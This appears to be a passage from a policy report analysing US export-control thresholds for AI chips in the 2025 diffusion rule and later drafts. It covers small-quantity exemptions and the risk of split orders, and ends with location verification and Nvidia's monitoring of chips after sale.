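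The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in April 2025 that the small-quantity limit was already out of date. It reported that the TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, and that those members expected future products to double or triple it again. Nvidia's specifications show about the same increase from the H100 to the GB300, but over roughly three years, and performance on 8-bit numbers rose only by a factor of two and a half.

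Fudan's analysts reported that the lowest band of the 2026 draft also covered chips equivalent to the GB300. If so, the draft may have had its own TPP limit. If "equivalent" meant equal in TPP, the limit was 60 million TPP, and it would have tightened over time in the same way as the 2025 figures.

### The quantities in the 2025 diffusion rule

The 2025 rule divided the world into three groups and used nearly every unit of count, with different units for different countries. The most trusted group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies would use advanced AI to support interests shared with the United States. Companies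 based there could generally buy chips for use there without a license or a quantity limit if they certified that they would follow certain restrictions. Once one buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS also had to receive the certification.

The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule kept the existing strict controls on them and gave them no allocation.

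The middle group contained every other country, including Poland, Romania, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the group included more than twenty NATO allies. The correct number was 19, but the complaint was reasonable, since the United States had promised to defend these allies.

#### Country allocations

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which Perkins Coie puts at about 50,000 high-end AI chips. BIS would presume approval of license applications until the country reached its allocation, and then refuse them. A country could receive up to double that, about 100,000 H100s, if its government gave the United States satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips.

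Under the small-quantity exception, each buyer could purchase up to 26.9 million TPP a year. According to Tom's Hardware, these purchases did not count toward the national limit.

The Polish company's 1,800 GB300s in Warsaw and Kraków total 108 million TPP, about 14 percent of Poland's three-year allocation. Its 1,200 in Bucharest would take 9 percent of Romania's. Seven companies with that many chips in Poland would have nearly exhausted the country's allocation, so buyers had a reason to apply early. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) told middle-group companies that they were in a race for the available quota.

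#### Approved operators

A company could avoid the race by getting BIS to approve it as a data-center operator. The approval came in two forms, and both required an intensive review and strict security measures.

A national validated end user, or national operator, had an allowance for each country where BIS approved it. The allowance began at 633 million TPP in early 2025, or about 40,000 H100s, and rose each quarter until it reached 5,064 million in 2027, or about 320,000. These chips did not count against the country's allocation. As Hughes Hubbard & Reed pointed out, one approved company could eventually hold more than six times as much as all the unapproved buyers in its country together. BIS set no limit on the number of national operators in a country, so the country allocation limited only what countries such as Poland or India could have without BIS vetting the operators.

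A universal validated end user, or universal operator, was a company from the most trusted group of countries, with approval to build in many countries. It had no fixed TPP limit, but it could put no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia, while one with 100,000 could have placed up to 7,000. This kind of limit grows with the company, which is partly why the Semiconductor Industry Association accused BIS of creating a worldwide oligopoly of large cloud providers.

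BIS wrote all the fixed limits in TPP but appears to have started from round numbers of H100s, a chip that was already two years old. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,825, so the allowance for national operators begins at exactly 40,000 chips and ends at exactly 320,000, and the small-quantity limit is almost exactly 1,700.

### The thresholds side by side

The next table converts the main thresholds, using a TPP of 15,832 for the H100 and 60,000 for the GB300. The last column repeats the conversion with the GB300's 8-bit result of 40,000, which changes how many GB300s fit under a limit set in TPP and how many H100s are equivalent to a limit set in GB300s.

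| Threshold | Unit of count | TPP (millions) | H100s | GB300s | With 8-bit performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Computing power supplied to restricted companies | 12 | 760 | 200 | 300 GB300s |
| 2025 small-quantity limit | One buyer, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 450 | 670 GB300s |
| 2026 draft, 1,000 chips | Installation or shipment (accounts differ) | 60 | 3,800 | 1,000 | 2,500 H100s |
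| 2025 national operator, early 2025 | One owner in one country | 633 | 40,000 | 10,600 | 15,800 GB300s |
| 2025 country allocation | One country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 13,200 | 19,800 GB300s |
| The same, with government assurances | One country, 2025–2027 | 1,580 | 100,000 | 26,300 | 39,500 GB300s |
| 2025 national operator, 2027 | One owner in one country | 5,064 | 320,000 | 84,400 | 126,600 GB300s |
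| 2026 draft, 100,000 chips | Installation | 6,000 | 379,000 | 100,000 | 253,000 H100s |
| 2026 draft, 200,000 chips | Installation, or one owner in one country | 12,000 | 758,000 | 200,000 | 505,000 H100s |

The rows for the 2026 draft assume that its figures refer to GB300s. If the figures instead covered any controlled chip, a buyer of H100s would have exceeded the lowest band at about a quarter of the computing power shown.

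The draft's lowest band is more than twice the 2025 small-quantity limit, which applied to each calendar year. A buyer that used the full 2025 limit for three years would have accumulated about 81 million TPP, or 1,345 GB300s. If the draft's 1,000 chips were a total for an installation rather than a yearly allowance, the 2025 limit would have allowed more chips than the draft by the third year.

The 2025 rule and the draft described by Reuters both tie assurances from foreign governments to a figure of 100,000 chips, but the match is mostly coincidental. The 2025 figure was 100,000 H100s for all of a country's unapproved buyers combined. The draft's figure was apparently 100,000 GB300s in a single installation, which is nearly four times as much computing power. The 2025 rule would have required assurances from a middle-group government at a much lower level, but the draft would have required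 them from allies too.

Measuring chips by 8-bit performance instead of official TPP can change which of two thresholds is larger. By official TPP, the draft's 100,000-chip line is equivalent to 379,000 H100s, more than the largest allowance for a national operator, which is 320,000. By 8-bit performance, the line is equivalent to 253,000 H100s and falls below that allowance. A government worried about how fast a buyer could train a model should compare performance in the number format that developers use for training, which may not be the one that sets a chip's TPP.

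The November 2026 threshold is the lowest in the table, but many of the largest data centers fall below it because it counts only the computing power supplied to restricted customers. A data center with 100,000 GB300s is below the threshold if it has no such customers. A much smaller one exceeds it by supplying a Chinese company with the computing power of 201 GB300s.

### Does risk grow with size?

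BIS wanted to control the large clusters used to train the most advanced models because those models could help hostile governments or terrorists build weapons and attack computer networks. It also said that every export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even one to a reliable company in an allied country. On this view, the government should review the sales that could supply such clusters and leave smaller sales mostly alone.

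The link between large clusters and advanced models is the best supported part of the argument. The 2025 rule's threshold for controlling model weights is 10^26 operations. At their theoretical peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 1,000 GB300s would need about 15 months to perform that many operations, and 200,000 would need two to three days. A buyer in the draft's lowest band could not have kept up with a leading developer.

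A large total does not always mean a large cluster. The 2025 country allocation would have covered 50,000 H100s whether they were in one building or spread across 500 universities and hospitals. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the controls applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". A limit on linked chips would match BIS's reasoning more closely, but officials would have to find out how a data center had connected its chips, whereas they can check a total from sales records.

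A large total could also become one cluster. If a single buyer had obtained a country's whole allocation and joined the chips, the cluster could have performed 10^26 operations in about 23 days at peak speed, or in two months at 40 percent of peak. BIS expected these buyers to develop models "short of the frontier", meaning behind the most advanced. The allocation could have kept them behind the leading developers only if those developers had moved well past 10^26 operations, as BIS expected.

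#### Likelihood and damage

A larger installation could do more damage in the wrong hands, but it isn't necessarily more likely to end up there. A hundred thousand chips fill a very large building with its own power supply, and an inspector would notice if they disappeared. A smuggler could move 300 chips far more easily. If several small buyers passed their chips to the same organization, that organization could assemble a large cluster from sales that were each too small for review. An exemption for small purchases therefore makes sense only if the government has some other way to detect such transfers.

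BIS had restricted chips for China since 2022 because it believed that military and intelligence services could use even a few of them. It added the argument from size for countries it trusted more. It assumed that a few hundred chips in Poland posed little danger, but that enough chips to train a leading model there would be dangerous.

Much of the worry about large foreign data centers concerned their customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the 2025 rule, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the beginning of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. These companies did not need to smuggle chips because they could rent them or build abroad. Size made this access more valuable,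 but the same buildings with only Malaysian customers would have caused less alarm. A threshold based on the customer, like the one adopted in November 2026, addresses this concern more directly than one based on size.

Some officials and analysts also wanted the largest data centers to be in America, regardless of the risk of diversion. In the same discussion, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, asked whether it was in the US national interest to build massive AI facilities "in the middle of the plains of Kazakhstan". The share of a company's computing power at home and abroad is a better measure for that purpose than the size of any one site, and BIS used shares for universal operators.

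Size thresholds also have an administrative advantage. Reviewing an application for 50 chips can take nearly as much work as reviewing one for 50,000. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the staff to run the 2025 rule during government cuts. If BIS can examine only some projects closely, it should probably start with those where a mistake would do the most harm.

#### Were the 2025 figures badly calibrated?

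The association called the 2025 rule "poorly calibrated" and "uninformed by accurate data". It pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same allocation, although India has about 2,000 times as many people. It also argued that a single large cloud company could use up a country's allocation, leaving nothing for its competitors, and that companies might ask for more than they needed in order to shut competitors out. The association represented companies that wanted to sell more chips, and it offered little data of its own, but the text of the rule clearly shows the inequality between countries.

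BIS said it based the allowances for national operators on an extensive analysis of the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast those clusters would grow. It intended the allowances to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the largest clusters. A uniform country allocation restricts India less if its main operators can get approval and stop drawing on the allocation. Large cloud companies from the most trusted group of countries had their own route as universal operators. To discourage speculative applications, BIS required a purchase order, which could be conditional on getting the license, and generally limited licenses to one year.

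These answers work best for the national operators, whose allowance rose eightfold in two years, but do little for buyers without approval. BIS had set the small-quantity limit "well below" what the most advanced models needed, and the gap would have widened every year because the limit was fixed while the largest clusters grew. BIS promised annual reviews of the allocations, but the country figure already covered the whole period to 2027. The association was right that ordinary customers would have run into limits that BIS had justified by pointing to a few leading developers.

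Whether a threshold should rise over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to keep foreign clusters a year behind American ones, the limit must rise as the largest American clusters grow. If the aim is to prevent a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, the limit should stay fixed or even fall, because American progress does not make such a model safer and better training methods let developers produce the same abilities with less computing power. BIS used both arguments when it tied the allowances for national operators to the pace of the leading developers and justified the controls on model weights partly by the dangerous abilities it expected above 10^26 operations.

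## Exemptions for small quantities and the problem of split orders

A government that sets a size threshold must decide what it still requires of buyers below it. Under a small-quantity exemption, the exporter checks that a sale meets published conditions and ships the chips without asking for permission. Under a simplified review, an official still decides on each sale, but with a shorter form, a deadline or a presumption of approval. The official can stop a suspicious sale, whereas under an exemption the government may learn of it only after the chips have left, if at all.

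The notification procedure for less powerful chips going to China falls between a full exemption and a licence requirement. BIS required exporters to give notice at least 25 days before shipping so that officials could look into the buyer.

### The 2025 exception for low processing performance

The 2025 diffusion rule contained a detailed exemption called License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP). Despite its name, the exception covered the most powerful data-center chips, but it limited each buyer to a total of 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the exception, as Holland & Knight note. The exception can therefore be assessed only from its text, since there is no experience of how it worked.

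The White House fact sheet accompanying the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the exception as covering "chip orders" of up to roughly 1,700 chips, which suggests a limit per order. But the limit in the regulation applied to the total a buyer received under the exception in a year, from all exporters and in any number of shipments.

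Suppose a private hospital in Warsaw had wanted to buy two racks of GB300s, which together hold 144 chips and have a TPP of 8.6 million. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), the sale would have gone as follows.

1. The exporter checks the destination and the owner. The exception covered every country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo. It excluded buyers anywhere whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's, were in one of those places.
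2. The hospital signs a statement. It confirms that it knows the chips are coming under the exception, agrees not to pass them to a prohibited user or use, and certifies that it has not already received 26.9 million TPP that year.
3. The exporter emails BIS before shipping, because the order is above 3.2 million TPP. A single rack of 72 GB300s would have crossed that line, while a buyer of H100s would have needed about 25 eight-chip servers. The text doesn't require the exporter to wait for a reply.
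4. Within 30 days of the shipment, the exporter sends BIS a copy of the hospital's statement.
5. The hospital can buy another 304 GB300s that year. If it reaches the limit, it must notify BIS itself.

The exception covered only direct sales, so the hospital could not have bought from a local distributor. It also did not cover transfers within a country, so the hospital would have needed separate authorization to sell its used servers to a clinic across town. But BIS did not limit how many buyers could use the exception.

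BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that a buyer would also certify that the new purchase would not take it over the yearly limit, but the form in the regulation did not include this statement. A buyer that had already received 26 million TPP could therefore have truthfully signed the form and ordered another 26 million. The delivery would have broken the limit, but the exporter might have had no warning because it could not see its competitors' sales.

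The form also asked for a general description of the goods and their classification, but not the quantity. To add up a buyer's purchases, officials would have needed other records, such as American export declarations. *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a government notice, introduced a code for exporters to enter on those declarations when they shipped under the exception. But servers shipped directly from a factory in Asia to Poland would not have appeared in those records.

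### Who counted as one buyer

All the companies in a group would have shared one allowance worldwide, because the regulation defined the "ultimate consignee" as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership over the items". In its explanation, BIS defined the term more loosely, as the entity that owned the chips. That could have meant each subsidiary separately, which would have given a company with ten subsidiaries ten allowances, but the regulation is the binding text.

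The definition gave no ownership percentage, so it did not settle how to count a joint venture that two firms owned equally. Read literally, it also made a government the ultimate parent of any universities it legally owned, so those universities together could have bought only about 450 GB300s a year. BIS probably did not intend this, since the White House named universities among the main beneficiaries, but nothing in the exception ruled it out.

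Another clause let a company headquartered in one of the most trusted countries count chips against the allowance of whoever would operate them, rather than its own. A German company that owned servers in ten Polish hospitals could have used ten allowances, and so accumulated the equivalent of 17,000 H100s in a year, if the hospitals ran the servers themselves.

### The exemption in the 2026 draft

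As Alper and Nellis describe it, the small-quantity exemption in the 2026 draft depended instead on what would happen to the chips after delivery.

| | 2025 exception | 2026 draft, as Reuters reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | Fewer than 1,000 chips in an installation |
| Buyer's undertaking | Not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses | To use software that prevents clustering |
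| Exporter's duty after delivery | To send BIS the buyer's statement | To monitor the chips |
| Companies in the same group | Shared one allowance | Not reported |
| New allowance each year | Yes | Not reported |

The 2025 exception restricted use only by repeating prohibitions that already applied. A buyer could link all its chips, add another 1,700 H100s the following year and link those too. The exporter had no further duties once it had filed the paperwork. Under the draft, both the exporter and the buyer would have had continuing duties, presumably for as long as the buyer kept the chips.

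Monitoring and software limits could restrain dishonest buyers as well as honest ones, if they worked and the buyer could not remove them. A certificate does little to restrain a front company set up to supply a smuggler, which will sign any statement and risks little by lying if it plans to disappear. But conditions on use would also have been a much heavier burden than certificates. The Warsaw hospital would have had to accept a supplier's continuing supervision of its computers and a limit on how it connected them, while in 2025 it would have had to sign a form.

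### The argument for exempting small buyers

The usual argument for exempting small quantities is that a small site poses little risk, chips sold in small lots stay in small lots, and officials can't review every order. The first claim is fairly strong for now, the second is weak, and the third justifies something narrower than an exemption.

#### Risk at a small site

BIS held that 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, was too little to "present significant national security risks". The arithmetic supports this for training the largest models. At their theoretical peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of that speed, they would need nearly five years.

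However, BIS controlled even small sales to China, so it did not think small quantities were harmless everywhere. The claim that they are harmless therefore depends on knowing who the buyer is, and an exemption makes this harder to find out.

The case for exempting small sites also weakens with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND paper (Sytsma, 2026), models what happens after a leading developer demonstrates a new AI ability. In the model, the cost of reproducing that ability falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The model is stylized and doesn't estimate when 1,700 H100s would become dangerous. But it suggests that a limit chosen because small sites lag behind the leaders can't guarantee that those sites will remain unable to do harm.

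#### Small lots and large ones

Smugglers already combine chips from several sources. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, amounting to tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. Most of the Chinese sellers reporters interviewed said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad, which have little or no business of their own.

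The reported deals were small enough for a few consignees to split under the 2025 allowance. One smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, which two consignees could have bought within the limit. Singapore's authorities arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. At the same price per chip, that would be about 7,800 H100s, or five allowances.

AI chip smuggling has also grown. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* cites a late 2023 estimate that volumes were relatively low, and a *Financial Times* report that more than $1 billion in AI chips was smuggled between April and July 2025.

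These cases show that networks of front companies existed, and that a network of five or ten was enough to move a valuable quantity of chips. They come from a period when most of the world could buy AI chips without a license, so smugglers had little reason to keep their purchases small. The cases therefore don't show how many smugglers would have used the 2025 exception.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the government to lower the limit for this reason. The company, which develops AI models and supported the diffusion rule as a whole, estimated that 1,700 H100s cost about $40 million and warned that purchases of that size without review posed smuggling risks. It did not propose a figure, and it accepted that the limit served legitimate commercial purposes. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wanted to keep from getting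 chips, but the price supports its argument, since a $40 million order is small only in comparison with the largest data centers.

#### Too many orders to review

The White House claimed the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below the limit. It gave no figures, but if the claim was right, an exemption would have spared BIS most of the work that a worldwide license requirement created. In the ChinaTalk discussion of the rule, Lennart Heim of RAND said the rule's designers knew the government was short of money for licensing and wanted to examine large shipments closely while broadly exempting small ones.

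This is a good reason not to decide on each small order in advance, but it does not justify going without records of them. In the same discussion, Jimmy Goodrich compared checking data centers without knowing where the chips were to finding a needle in a haystack. Unrecorded small sales make that search harder. A computer could add up thousands of small purchases by owner and address, leaving officials to examine only the unusual patterns, but it would need the quantities that the 2025 form did not request.

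The White House also called the exception an improvement for buyers, which was true in some places. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS analysis, points out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a license for any advanced chip and could now have bought some without one. But a university in Warsaw had previously needed neither a license nor a certificate, so the exception added paperwork.

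### How ten small purchases become a large one

An organization could try to keep the government from examining a large cluster by finding or setting up ten companies that have no common owner on paper and having each buy few enough chips to stay just within the exemption.

| | 2025 exception | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's share | 26.9 million TPP | 999 GB300s, or 59.9 million TPP |
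| Ten companies together | 269 million TPP | 599 million TPP |
| In H100-equivalents | 17,000 | 38,000 |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations at peak 16-bit speed | 69 days, using H100s | 46 days |

At Anthropic's price, the ten purchases in 2025 would have cost about $400 million. Real training runs would take perhaps two or three times as long as the table shows, but either cluster could finish one within a year. Such a cluster is far larger than the small sites used to justify an exemption.

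The ten companies would also have had new allowances every January, so they could have bought 807 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. That is slightly more than the 790 million that BIS allocated to a whole country for those three years, and none of it would have counted against the country's allocation.

After buying the chips in separate orders, the organization still has to combine their computing power. It has three ways to do this, and the two schemes would have dealt with them differently.

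| Method | 2025 exception | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Move all the chips to one site and one user | Unlawful without further authorization, but hard to notice | Monitoring might reveal the move |
| Leave the chips where they are and link the sites | Allowed, unless the user or use was prohibited | The software condition would forbid it |
| Rent computing power from all ten owners and keep the sites separate | Allowed, unless the user or use was prohibited | Not mentioned in press accounts |

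Linking distant sites is slower and harder than working in one building, so the organization would probably prefer to move the chips. Renting would not give it one large cluster for training, but would still let it run many copies of a finished model. The draft's two conditions make most sense together. Without monitoring, a buyer could move the chips and remove the software, while monitoring alone would still let a buyer link chips that stayed where the exporter expected them to be.

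The draft might still have needed a rule on ownership. As reported, it did not specify whether one company with ten sites of 999 chips each could claim the exemption ten times. If it could, the company would not have needed front companies to get around the threshold.

### Legal answers and their cost to honest buyers

#### Counting by parent and by year

Counting a corporate group's purchases together does not stop a buyer from splitting an order among ten companies that have different owners on paper. It also works only if someone enforces the ownership test. The license requirement for companies with Chinese parents dates from 2023, yet Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a claim that overseas subsidiaries of such companies acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips because BIS was not enforcing the requirement.

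For an honest group, the burden is mostly coordination. A subsidiary in Chile must find out what its sister company in Poland has bought before it can sign a certificate. A university with no affiliates would barely be affected, but one that belongs to a state system might share its allowance with dozens of others.

Because a yearly total resets every January, a buyer could receive 1,700 H100s on 31 December and another 1,700 the next day. Counting chips over any twelve-month period would prevent this, and counting all the chips a buyer holds would also prevent slow accumulation.

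Yearly limits disadvantage some honest buyers who order rarely but in bulk. A university that replaces its supercomputer every five years and wants 600 GB300s at once would have exceeded the 2025 limit, while one that bought 400 every year could have accumulated 2,000 over those five years. The first university could have applied for a license, but it would have faced a review that the larger buyer avoided.

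#### Banning artificial splitting

An older Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exception, for shipments below a certain dollar value, guards against split orders more broadly. It forbids exporters and buyers to split or adjust orders to get under the limit, whether they act alone or together, and restricts each consignee to twelve times the value limit in a year. The 2025 exception had a yearly limit but no ban on splitting or adjusting orders. BIS's general prohibition on evading license requirements would have applied anyway, but an explicit ban would have warned exporters that ten buyers acting together could break the rule even if none exceeded its allowance.

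Intent is hard to prove. A research institute with money for 470 GB300s might buy 448 because that is the most it can get without a license. Under the wording of the older exception, it has adjusted its order to meet the limit, even though its purchase should worry no one. A ban aimed at several buyers acting for the same hidden user would not affect the institute, but officials would have to show that the buyers were connected.

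#### Red flags

Exporters can look for signs that a buyer is a front. When BIS dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it published a list of red flags for AI chips. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* reports that these include a customer with no online presence or with an address associated with shell companies. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* also lists among them sudden jumps in orders, residential addresses and inadequate data-center infrastructure. BIS advised exporters to check the customer's date of incorporation and ownership structure as well, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*.

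These checks would catch careless smugglers. Ten companies founded in the same month, with no websites and no data centers, should alarm any supplier that sees all of them. But if each company buys from a different supplier, no supplier sees the pattern, so someone in the government still has to compare sales across suppliers.

An established university passes such checks easily because it has a campus, a history and a machine room. A start-up has more trouble, because it may be three months old, work from an apartment and place its first large order the week after it raises money. Suppliers that fear penalties may turn such customers away rather than investigate them.

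#### Duties on the buyer

A government can also make buyers responsible for what happens to the chips later. The November 2026 rule shows how extensive such duties can be, although it has a different purpose. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must tell recipients to get permission before they start supplying significant computing power to restricted companies, and to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. BIS also expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks that data centers make. Katten warns that if a data center refuses to provide this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, so the data center can lose its supply.

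If duties of this kind applied to small purchases, they could catch an organization that rents from ten owners, since each owner would have to ask who its customer was and who was behind it. A university that shares its computers with visiting researchers and spin-off companies would have to check people it now admits with a password. Legal duties also constrain honest buyers more than dishonest ones, because a shell company can close and leave American officials with nobody to punish, while a university has property, staff and a reputation to lose.

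#### A lower limit

Trump administration officials considered a blunter change, reducing the limit from 1,700 H100s to 500, according to a source quoted in InnovationAus' *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*, a Reuters report. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* attributes the same figure to former officials, who offered stronger customer checks as an alternative. Another law firm's note, Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, listed abolishing the exception as a possibility.

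With a limit of 500, the organization in the example would have needed 34 front companies to obtain 17,000 H100s. For each additional company, it would have had to invent an owner and open an account, giving suppliers another chance to become suspicious. But the limit would have allowed only about 130 GB300s, so a buyer would have needed a license for its second full rack. On CSIS's estimate of hardware progress, it would have allowed only about 64 chips of the kind on sale in 2027, fewer than one of today's racks holds.

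Buyers in most countries have not needed the exception since November 2026, when BIS removed it along with the worldwide license requirement. A Polish university can again buy chips for its own research without a license. But the new rule added Malaysia to the countries that need licenses, and a university there can no longer use the exception, even for a single server.

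## What exporters must monitor after the sale

The 2026 draft would have made exporters monitor the chips in exempt installations, but Alper and Nellis don't report how, how often or for how long, or what an exporter would have had to do if chips disappeared. The Warsaw hospital with 144 GB300s might have had to answer a letter once a year or run software that reported on its computers around the clock.

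Monitoring could cover where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them or what they compute. Each calls for different evidence.

| What the exporter monitors | Evidence it could obtain | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Timed signals from the chips, visits to the site | Chips that are offline, copied identity keys |
| Ownership | Company registers, contracts, signed statements | Hidden owners, a later sale of the chips or the company |
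| Users | The operator's customer list and identity checks | Customers who resell access or act for someone else |
| Computation | Readings of power use, activity and network traffic | The purpose of the work, the model and the data |

A chip can change owners without moving. If the hospital sold its servers to a trading firm and leased them back, monitoring software would still show the same chips in the same room. The exporter would learn of the sale only from documents or from the new owner.

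Chip users are harder to track than chip owners. A hospital's own staff use its chips, but a cloud company may have thousands of customers who have no contract with the chip's exporter. The exporter must rely on the cloud company to identify these customers, which it must do from information the customers provide.

Readings from the machines give some idea of what the chips are doing. Weeks of heavy, steady activity on a large group of chips might indicate that the customer is training a model, but running a popular AI service could look much the same. To tell them apart with confidence, the exporter might need to see the customer's software or data, which some customers could hardly share, such as a hospital with patient records. Readings of network traffic are more useful for detecting links between chips, which a separate software condition in the draft would have forbidden.

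Location checks could reveal that the ten front companies in the earlier example had moved their chips to one building. If the companies instead rented all their chips to one organization, only information about users would help. Practical work has nevertheless focused on location, because an exporter can check it remotely without learning much about the customer.

### How location checking works

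IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal from an AI policy think tank, defines location verification as a secure way to confirm that a chip's reported location is genuine. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals can be forged and often can't get through the walls of a data center. The usual alternative to GPS is to measure how quickly the chip responds to a message.

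1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which shows which chip replied.
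4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks can repeat the check. The chip must lie within all the resulting circles, so the area where they overlap is smaller than any one of them.

The calculation depends on a physical limit. An engineer at the chip company Rambus, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, puts the top speed of an internet signal at about two-thirds of the speed of light. That is about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so

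maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. It could be in Singapore or the south of Malaysia, but not in China, since even Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, which can carry signals at close to the speed of light, and raise the limit to 750 km, which still rules out China.

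#### The error from network delay

Real replies take longer than the formula assumes. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a paper on a location protocol, notes that internet delays are not directly proportional to physical distance. Cables follow indirect routes, traffic waits in queues, and the chip needs time to calculate its signature. If the signature takes 3 milliseconds, that alone adds 300 km to the maximum distance.

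All of these errors make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a chip that is near or far away. For example, a chip in Malaysia on a congested network and a chip in Shanghai might both take 60 milliseconds to reply.

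Landmarks must therefore be fairly close to the chips. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post, assumes a response limit of 6 milliseconds and a slow network. At the speed of light in fiber, chips up to 600 km from the landmark could respond in time, but on the slow network only those within 100 km could. According to the post, placing trusted servers this close together could be prohibitive, especially in places prone to smuggling.

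The method also works better for some countries than for others. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam. For southern Malaysia, a delay ten times as long would be short enough.

#### Copied keys and silent chips

The timing shows where the key is, but it shows where the chip is only if nobody has copied the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. An ordinary computer in an approved data center could then respond in place of a chip running in another country. They propose identifying each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. The results are promising, but a working system would have to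 distinguish hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, which is much harder.

A smuggler could also disconnect the chips. Lost contact would be a possible sign of trouble, but chips also stop reporting when they break, sit in storage or lose their network connection. A monitoring rule therefore needs a deadline for restoring contact and someone to visit the site if it is missed.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

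Nvidia already has a system that does part of this monitoring. In December 2025 it introduced an optional service for data center operators that tracks power use, faults and performance. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data center chips. A small program on each server sends readings to an online service that Nvidia runs. The program can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so customers can inspect it.

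The service also checks identity. The chip measures its own software and settings and signs the results, which Nvidia compares with the expected values every day or on request. This works only on the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, and on its successor, Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, from the older Hopper generation, can send ordinary readings but can't take part in the signed check. This is a serious gap because many of the known smuggling cases involve the H100.

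Nvidia's technical description explains how the service confirms a chip's identity but not how it determines the chip's location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company's location software estimates a chip's position from its readings and network delays. The article adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the service.

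Nvidia has gradually made the service less optional. It reportedly first required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The operators will be able to confirm the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, and Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

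Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 chips. Two or three large data centers could hold that many, and the draft's middle band covered single installations of up to 100,000. The requirement also leaves out hospitals, universities and ordinary companies, the buyers that the draft's exemption was meant for. A smuggler would have no reason to install the program, so the system can expose smuggling only if Nvidia compares the chips that report in with those it has sold and looks for the missing ones.

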